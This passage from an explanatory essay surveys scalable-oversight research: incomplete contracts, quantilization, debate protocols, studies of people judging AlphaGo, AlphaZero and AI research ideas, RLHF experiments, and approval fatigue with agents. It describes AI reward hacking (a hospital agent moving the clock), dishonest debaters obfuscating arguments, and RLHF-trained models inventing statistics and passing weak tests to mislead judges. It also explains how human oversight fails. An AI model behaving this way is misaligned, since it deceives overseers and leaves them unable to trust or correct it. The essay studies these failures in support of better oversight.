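She can, however, gain by being unpredictable. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved that whenever the best fixed share is above zero, the principal can do better by drawing the share at random. If she tosses a coin to choose between 50% and 60% in the example above, her guaranteed average rises from 25 to 26.25, provided the agent's options don't depend on the toss. The most damaging hidden action at 50% produces 50 for free. At 60% the agent would turn it down, because it would earn him 30 and the known action would leave him 35.

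These results assume that the agent gains nothing from an action except his pay. If a hidden action could give him a private benefit of up to 11, the principal's best guarantee from a fixed share falls from 25 to 16. If the benefit could reach 75, she has no guarantee. Carroll therefore warns that the model does not suit cases where the agent could steal the whole output.

The results also assume that the principal can see the true output. Suppose the agent can enter 100 in the accounts without producing anything. With a half share, he collects 50 for no effort, twice what the known action would leave him. The principal, who thought she was guaranteed 25, loses 50. The hospital's agent did much the same when it moved the clock.

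For AI, the results depend almost entirely on this last assumption. A reward in reinforcement learning is only a number, so a developer can make it as large as she likes and still keep all the output. If the agent maximises reward, a large enough reward makes it produce close to y or more, even if it has many options that nobody has thought of. But this guarantee covers only output as the developer measures it, so it doesn't protect against reward hacking.

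*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the premise that measures and instructions always leave something out. It compares an AI's reward function to an incomplete contract, which does not specify what to do in every contingency. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, but people fill the gaps with laws and customs. For example, a hospital manager's contract does not need a clause that forbids falsifying waiting times. The paper proposes research on AI that can fill gaps as people do, but it offers no theorem. An overseer would still need evidence that the AI fills the gaps correctly and acts accordingly.

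### Choosing from the best of what a trusted person might do

Another approach is to keep the faulty score but limit how hard the AI pursues it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea, called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market. If it maximises its winnings, it may cause a market crash, because its goal does not penalise one.

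A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those a competent trader might take in the same position. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, weighted by how likely the trader was to take it.

Suppose q is 1%. The top 1% of actions had a hundredth of the total probability and now have all of it, so each is 100 times as likely as before, and every other action has probability zero. The expected harm can therefore be at most 100 times what it was, or 1/q times in general. The overseer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, or even that they exist, but does have to know roughly how much harm the trusted person would do. Harm must also never be negative. Otherwise the good results of some actions could offset the bad results of others in the average, and the AI might then select only the bad ones.

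In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, an AI that takes the highest-rated plan always selects the harmful one. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the top ten, so it selects the harmful plan 10% of the time. That is exactly 100 times the 0.1% chance of picking it at random from all 1,000, so the bound cannot be tighter.

Whether this is safe enough depends on how rarely the trusted person does harm and on how many choices the AI makes. If the trader would cause a crash with one action in a million, the quantilizer would cause one with at most one action in 10,000. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of a crash could be as high as 10%.

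The hospital would find it harder to get a useful bound. Suppose that one hospital manager in 500 would cut the recorded wait by moving the clock. Because that option has the best score, a quantilizer with q at 1% would choose it 20% of the time. If the staff had assumed that only one manager in a million would do this, they would have calculated a risk of one in 10,000.

The risk can compound when harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires two actions in a row, each of which the trusted person would take one time in 1,000. The person would cause it once in a million attempts. An AI that picks from the top 1% at each step might take each action 10% of the time and cause the disaster once in 100 attempts, which is 10,000 times as often as the person. If the designers instead have the AI rank complete two-step plans and pick from the top 1% of those, it would cause the disaster at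 most once in 10,000 attempts.

Quantilization also rules out most good surprises. A tenth-century builder would practically never draw an air conditioner, so an AI that picks from the top 1% of builders' ideas would practically never propose one. If a brilliant idea would occur to the trusted person once in a million attempts, the designers would have to set q at about one in a million to make the AI likely to choose it. At that setting, a harm that the person would cause once in a million attempts could become certain.

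### Debate and why a short one can be enough

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that needs a judge who can settle small questions correctly. It doesn't tie the AI to human behaviour or require an automatic measure of success.

Two AIs see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. One side wins exactly what the other loses. Developers use the verdicts as rewards in training. After training, people can use the AI's opening answer without a debate.

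For example, suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had considered neither the passport nor the service. Debate can deal with options that the overseer never listed because Bob gains by naming anything important that Alice left out. In the hospital example, a second AI could win by pointing to the line of the trajectory that moves the clock.

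Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A simple example shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice's answer rests on ten subclaims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. At the bottom there are a million small claims, too many for anyone to check. Bob picks one subclaim he disputes, then one of the ten beneath it, and continues until he reaches one of the small claims at the bottom.

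If the ten subclaims together would prove Alice's answer, and the answer is false, then at least one subclaim must be false. Bob picks a false one, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After six steps, the judge reaches a single small claim that is false. If everything Alice said is true, Bob has no false claim to lead the judge to. Either way, the judge follows six steps and settles one question. If only one of the million small claims were false, a judge who instead checked 1,000 of them at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding it.

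### What the theorem says

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to work out which problems a judge could decide with the help of a debate. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a program can solve problems in the class P without help. If an AI gives it a proposed solution to check, it can decide problems in the class NP, which includes puzzles such as large sudokus that may be hard to solve but are easy to check. If it judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

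The proof is short because a standard theorem translates any PSPACE problem into the question of whether the first player in a game can win whatever the opponent plays. Alice and Bob can settle this by playing the game, and the judge only has to see who won. A beginner can likewise score a finished Go game between two champions without being able to evaluate any of their moves.

For a more concrete example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She also states, correctly, that 41,538 of them are below 500,000, which commits her to 36,962 in the upper half, where there are really 36,960. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. Besides adding and subtracting, the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

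Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The results show that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit a strong AI, but not that people are good enough judges. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have to rebut it with premises that both AIs accept but the judge rejects. A majority vote among several judges might help, but only experiments with people can establish how much.

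A judge may be able to decide a debate about an unfamiliar subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters can narrow their disagreement to one logical inference, and the judge may be able to check whether it follows without knowing what its terms mean. Our tenth-century householder might similarly judge a debate about an air conditioner if the debaters could reduce it to small experiments with gases and pumps. In either case, the judge would depend on the debaters to find the right point to disagree about.

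Some questions will be too hard even for the debaters. The judge should then reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could do better in the time available. If winning this way is too easy, the AIs will plead ignorance about everything, which people would notice. They might not notice an AI that should have admitted ignorance but didn't, if its opponent couldn't expose it.

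### Flaws that nobody can find

In the theorem, both debaters can compute anything, so Bob always finds the false subclaim. Real AI systems have limited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can exploit this limit by splitting an easy question into hard subclaims. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate.

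Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both AIs can use a fast test to learn that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both AIs know that at least one range does, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The security of the widely used RSA encryption system depends on this difficulty. Bob has to guess, and as Alice keeps dividing the ranges, his chance of ending up at a factor becomes negligible.

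Bob could tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, and in this example he could demonstrate the fast test. But most questions have no such test, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about any correct argument. A judge who believes him will reject honest arguments, while one who insists that he locate the flaw will accept obfuscated ones.

### Protocols that an honest AI can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. An honest debater needs little more computing power than working through the argument once would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays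 the same however long the argument is.

They illustrate how this would work with imprecise human opinions using a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to three quarters.

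Here the number of judgements needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's opinions. If a change in opinion moves the conclusion by no more than the same amount, the number does not grow with the length of the argument. However, with the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step still takes millions of judgements. Researchers seldom try to make the constants in such proofs small, so a practical version might need far fewer.

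The main restriction on doubly-efficient debate is that there must be a complete argument that people could check, even if checking all of it would take them years. The method therefore helps overseers who lack time but does much less for those who lack understanding, since an AI may reach a correct conclusion for which nobody can write such an argument. The proofs also assume that the judge's answers, or the average of many raters' answers, are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

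Earlier work used two competing AIs because the classic theorems, in which a single AI proves its answers to a weak checker, do not hold when the checking relies on human judgement as a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single AI and extends some of these proof methods to computations that consult an outside source, which could be a human judge. An overseer who used such a method would not have to train an opposing AI.

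### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. At the last level of splitting, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimate. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she got its direction right and loses if she got it wrong. She also receives a small reward at the start for giving an answer that agrees with Bob's first estimate.

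Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is therefore certain that the whole claim is false, but Alice cannot gain by challenging any of his ten probabilities, because whichever subclaim she picks will be true about nine times in ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. He needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each level. One part of the factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her claims into small groups.

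An honest Alice also faces a harder task, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by giving somewhat low probabilities to many of its subclaims. She can be sure of winning only if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot change the conclusion much. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that this majority is an illusion is at most 4%, even if the errors are related. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to hold is much more fragile, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make it certain that at least one fails.

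The protocol must reject a true claim if Alice has no stable argument for it, because the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. An overseer who uses the protocol will lose some good strategies, but a dishonest Alice still cannot win on average against a Bob who plays well.

The reward for honesty may be very small. With six levels and arguments as stable as the one about the drug, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average gain of only 1/16,384 of the largest reward available in the last round. Training would have to detect that gain among much larger random variations. The proof could also contain errors. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake.

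### Whether computing power is the right thing to model

These theorems about debate all treat the AI's advantage over people as greater computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the advantage is more likely to be facts that the AI has learned and people haven't. They doubt that any AI will solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE ones, since no known kind of computer seems able to do so efficiently. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not a clear exception, because it probably succeeds by having learned something about the proteins that occur in nature, which are far from the hardest cases.

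An honest winning strategy can exist without the AIs ever finding it in training. Earlier proofs mostly assume that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters have to learn this from successive verdicts, without ever being told the correct answers.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. Alice can use either of two arguments. One leads the judge to the truth whatever Bob says, and with the other, the verdict depends on Bob's reply. She doesn't know which is which, so she starts with a random answer and a random argument and changes them only when she loses. She has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the argument whose verdict depends on Bob's reply. If Bob's replies happen to support her, she wins every round and never changes her wrong answer. Over 1,000 rounds, this means at least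 250 wrong answers on average.

Bob has no reason to reply like this if he wants to win the round. But suppose his training only minimises the rounds he loses in the worst case, where Alice has a true answer and an unbeatable argument every time. He then loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses he could have avoided. Bob then always opposes Alice, and the average number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

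Even with that change, competition can work worse than cooperation. In another constructed set of problems, opposed debaters may get half of their answers wrong, while two AIs that cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. Cooperation is dangerous if the AIs have aims of their own, because neither is then trying to expose a lie. The model excludes this danger by assuming that cooperating debaters want to give correct answers.

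When an AI learns from ordinary labelled examples, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate at which the labels are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that in debate, the error rate may always stay above the rate at which the judge makes mistakes. In one simple case, a judge who makes 20 mistakes on average causes at least 30 wrong answers on average, whatever learning method the debaters use. In harder cases, the number of wrong answers grows with the judge's mistakes multiplied by the errors the debaters would have made with a perfect judge. If they would have made 10 errors, 20 mistakes by the judge could lead to hundreds of wrong answers.

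These results are worst cases in artificial problems, and they don't show how often real training would go wrong. They also don't explain how a judge could check a fact that only the AI has learned. Prover-estimator debate may help with some of these facts. If Alice says that most of a million patient records show a drug working, Bob can question individual records, the judge can look them up, and a few errors won't change the conclusion. But this kind of debate would not help with the unfamiliar rules of thumb that Bowkis and colleagues describe if the AI could not break them into pieces a person could check.

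## Studies of people judging AI strategies and plans

The proofs about debate assume that people judge small questions correctly. Several groups have measured how well people judge an AI's moves, ideas, answers or code by comparing their verdicts with the truth. The comparison is easiest in board games, because the rules determine who won.

### Move 37 and the rest of the match

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts took for a blunder, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, and went on to win that game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that the move completely surprised the commentators and Lee, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

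Professionals may have misread much more than that one move. Players of the eighth and ninth ranks, the two highest, analysed the first two games and thought that the play had favoured Lee before it shifted to AlphaGo. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, suspected that it had never favoured Lee and that his chances had fallen steadily from the start. People judge a Go position largely by how much territory each side seems to hold, and they expected a strong opponent to build a visible lead. But AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as one by a wide margin. If Yudkowsky was right, the experts judged AlphaGo by a sign of good play that had worked well against people but told them little about AlphaGo.

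He concluded that spectators should distrust their own objections, because a spectator who thinks one move is best when AlphaGo plays another has probably misjudged one of the two. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, playing some strange moves that really were bad. Yudkowsky added a note saying that the loss at least partly invalidated his post. He now thought that many of AlphaGo's moves looked stupid because people could not understand them, but that a few others were mistakes.

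Spectators could not tell AlphaGo's good moves from its bad ones when it played them. Trusting their own judgement would have led them to reject Move 37, but deferring to AlphaGo would have meant defending the moves that lost the fourth game. The final score helps only a little, because it applies to a whole game and not to single moves. Yudkowsky pointed out that people see the benefit of a good move only in the one continuation that the players happen to choose.

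Yudkowsky thought that stronger Go programs would settle the question within a few years, as stronger programs already had in chess, where an expert who disagrees with the program is almost certainly wrong. Hospital staff, however, have no stronger program they can use to check their agent's schedule.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

People who misjudge a good move because they lack some knowledge might be able to learn what they are missing. Schut and colleagues tried to teach people chess knowledge from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game only by playing against itself.

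They first searched the program's internal activity for concepts, meaning units of knowledge that lead to a plan. They kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and only if they could teach it to another AI program. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each concept and used them as puzzles.

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

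| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the gains five, three, two and one puzzle. Nobody took the second test without the lesson, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

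In one example shown to a grandmaster, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster would have chosen at the start. The detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the protection of Black's king, though it looks like a wasted move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the detour "clever" after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

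Another lesson, on positions in which AlphaZero accepts having fewer pieces or pawns in return for more space, failed. Before the lesson, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle, though not all of the plan behind it. In a test puzzle after the lesson, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because the opponent could reply with a rook, but AlphaZero's calculations treated that rook as misplaced. Several times, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters found it hard to set aside familiar principles, such as bringing the king to safety early.

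A wrong answer did not always mean that a grandmaster had failed to understand. People get tired and play against other people, so they often choose a simpler or safer move over the theoretically best one. AlphaZero's training assumed a perfect opponent and did not penalise slow wins. Similarly, an overseer who rejects an AI's plan may understand it but want something different.

It is less clear how much such teaching would help an overseer. The grandmasters had to find good moves, whereas an overseer has to judge moves that the AI has already found. Their comments suggest that judging was easier, since they could often explain why a move worked once they had seen the calculations. But nobody showed them a bad plan with equally impressive calculations, so we can't tell how much they were evaluating the moves and how much they were trusting a program they knew was stronger. The study shows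 that people can learn some concepts previously found only in a machine. It doesn't show how many of these concepts people can learn, because the ones taught had passed a test of teachability and the students were among the best players in the world.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

A computer can check a chess move quickly, but someone usually has to carry out a research idea to find out whether it works. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) arranged 43 such trials.

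They started with ideas from their earlier study for new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias or make answers more factual. Human experts had written some of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them one idea at random from a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without being told which. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each handed in the code and a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed the idea.

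| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores fell further for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures, by margins too large to attribute to chance. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

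The first scores are a form of approval, since the reviewers gave them before anyone had seen results. On average, these scores almost exactly matched the effectiveness of human ideas but overestimated that of AI ideas by nearly two points. Something about the AI ideas in particular therefore made them look better than they were, rather than the reviewers being too optimistic about research in general. This fits the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that reviewers know what to look for in human work but miss the weaknesses of AI work, although the study was not designed to test that explanation.

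The averages also don't show how poorly reviewers' initial scores predicted which individual ideas would score well later. The correlation between the scores before and after was weak in most cases. Among the AI's ideas, those that reviewers first rated as more exciting even tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. Such scores would have been little help to an AI company deciding which of an agent's ideas to pursue.

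Si and colleagues checked for more mundane explanations. Six of the AI ideas included plans for experts or native speakers to rate the results. These plans impressed reviewers but were too expensive, so the researchers used automatic ratings instead. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions. Reviewers rated the code for AI and human ideas equally on quality and thought that both had followed the original ideas about equally closely. People spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, which may have contributed a little.

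The written reviews suggest that reviewers went wrong because they often took success for granted before the experiments. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the method might well not work. Afterwards, nearly all reviewers considered the results. They also noticed problems that were already visible in the original proposal, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with established methods. Seeing an experiment seems to make people think of questions that they don't ask about a description.

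The AI model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well have better ideas. All the ideas also concerned prompting, so the gap could be larger or smaller in research on other topics. The effort it took to discover the gap probably matters more for oversight. Carrying out the ideas took about 4,400 hours of skilled work, whereas reviewing the results took about 160. Testing the ideas was also safe, because a failed prompting method only wastes time. The hospital could not try out 24 of its agent's ideas on patients to learn which ones were harmful.

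### Training an AI on people's ratings

Unlike AlphaGo and AlphaZero, chatbots learn from people's opinions of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, predicts how people would rate an answer, and that prediction determines the reward. If people's ratings contain mistakes, training may teach a chatbot to exploit those mistakes.

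Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

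The training rewards were substitutes for such judgements. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on earlier judgements of arguments about the passages and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

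| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before → after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, but people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the specialised reward model, readers did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

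The judges worked at least as hard on the answers from after training. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the wrong answers had become more convincing. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with invented statistics that readers believed. The trained model's incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that a student typically wrote. They were also harder to read, so the students relied more on those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%. The trained model's program still misled the person judging it, because it passed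 every test that person wrote.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their remaining wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the faulty reward was the cause.

Later work has cast doubt on how much this experiment reveals about normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages to a small fraction of their length before giving them to the model. Another AI model compared the shortened passages with the originals and judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all. In a rerun of the original training, the model came to answer with the same letter,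 A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned very little, but unlike the original model, it did not get worse as its reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain models for the other two setups. In the programming task, the code had cut off around a third of the problem descriptions, which is less drastic than the cuts in the reading task. But it also limited the length of the programs, which could explain why they became so dense.

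According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real human evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this, and that the judges in the earlier work it drew on had other ways of checking the arguments.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary chatbots. When the model could find the right answer, giving it was an effective way to get a high reward, and training made the model more accurate. The human results are still informative about cases where the model can't find the right answer and the reward can't check for it. Training then makes answers more persuasive, and readers may accept them even when they have the passage to check against. An overseer who rewards strategies that nobody can evaluate would create this situation.

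The criticism also does not show that the incentive is harmless elsewhere. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward misleading people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but in a test involving product recommendations the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

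One possible remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for them only after raters have seen a simulation of what happens when they follow the AI's advice. In its human study, some shoppers used a model trained this way and others used one trained on immediate ratings. The hypothesis was that shoppers would become less satisfied with the second model once they learned how their purchases had turned out, much as the scores of the AI's research ideas fell after somebody tried them. Simulating an outcome is safer than letting it happen, but it helps only if the simulation includes the harm. In the hospital example, somebody would have to simulate what happens to the patients as well as the recorded wait.

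### Approving an agent's plans and actions

A person who works with an AI agent usually judges it in the middle of a job, when the agent presents a plan or asks permission for its next action and the person decides whether it may go ahead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current products make this task very hard to do well. It is a position paper that collects other people's research and does not report an experiment.

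They describe a user who, besides getting their own work done, must judge each request as an expert would, think about possible side effects and remember what the agent has already done. Meanwhile, the agent produces reasoning, tool calls and changes of plan faster than anyone can read them. As a result, after many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which researchers call approval fatigue.

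People also take shortcuts when they judge an AI agent's work. Research cited by Mitchell and colleagues found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both habits make sense if the agent is honest and competent, but an agent can depart from its plan. Students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted faulty programs because the programs had passed their tests.

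Showing people the agent's proposal first can make their judgement worse. People tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own opinion. A reviewer who reads the hospital agent's plan to "standardise timing" might never ask when to start measuring a patient's wait. If the reviewer had first written down how to measure it, the change in measurement would be easier to notice.

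A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading would approve 100%. An organisation can tell the two apart only if it knows which requests were harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant some. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage its research and checks whether the usual oversight catches it. They note that the proposal concentrates on automated oversight, but the same method could test people.

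One careless approval can cause great damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples, neither involving a scheming AI, in which a single change got through the ordinary checks. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

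Mitchell and colleagues worry most about what happens over time. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise agents. Programmers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review, and beginners may never acquire the skills to review it. Developers may also train new agents on records of people's approvals. If those people weren't paying attention, the training would reward whatever they let through.

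They suggest measures such as pausing at important decisions, giving users displays that help them catch up with what an agent has done, and rotating reviewers before they tire. Employers could also set aside time for people to practise the work that agents normally do. These measures are plausible because they address known weaknesses of human attention, but they would slow agents down, and companies buy agents largely for speed.

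### What more reviewers could fix

Some of the failures described so far come from a lack of time. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the official answers came from groups of three to five people who read the passages without a time limit. Ordinary readers could therefore answer the questions, but three minutes was too short. In the programming task, each problem came with about 34 tests written by people who also had no time limit, whereas the students in the pilot study wrote 2.4 on average. An organisation could reduce such errors by hiring more reviewers and giving each one less to do.

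Reviewing 1,000 requests takes under three hours at ten seconds each but 83 hours at five minutes each. A serious review of a difficult argument takes much longer. Six people spent about four person-months reviewing a single document in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its models could not scheme successfully, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The reviewers found new and important problems, including a claim that severe harm requires great stealth, which the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases contradict.

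Dividing the work among reviewers can also hide a strategy that takes several steps. Suppose one reviewer allows the hospital's agent to edit the timing software to correct a spelling mistake, and a week later another reviewer allows it to "apply updated settings". Each request looks harmless to the person who sees it. Somebody still has to follow the whole sequence of actions, and adding reviewers doesn't reduce that work.

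Before the lesson, the four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move in about a quarter of the puzzles, so a vote among more grandmasters would probably still have picked the wrong move most of the time. To improve, they needed a lesson from a teacher that already knew the answers. If the only possible teacher is the AI being supervised, its overseers have to decide whether to believe what it teaches them.

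The reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues were experts with enough time, but they were predicting the results of experiments that nobody had done. Some additional reviewers might have pointed out the missing comparisons and the computing costs, but only the experiments could show whether a method worked.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers make mistakes because they lack time by giving some of them as much time as they want. If the mistakes disappear, the organisation needs more staff or fewer requests. If the mistakes remain, it can try teaching the reviewers the background or running a small, reversible trial. When neither is possible, the overseers have to rely on something other than their own judgement of the strategy.

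### Auditing what people understand

AI companies face both problems in their own research. Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development in August 2026 as "led" by Claude, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that his colleagues were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models, and that he himself barely looked at raw code any more.

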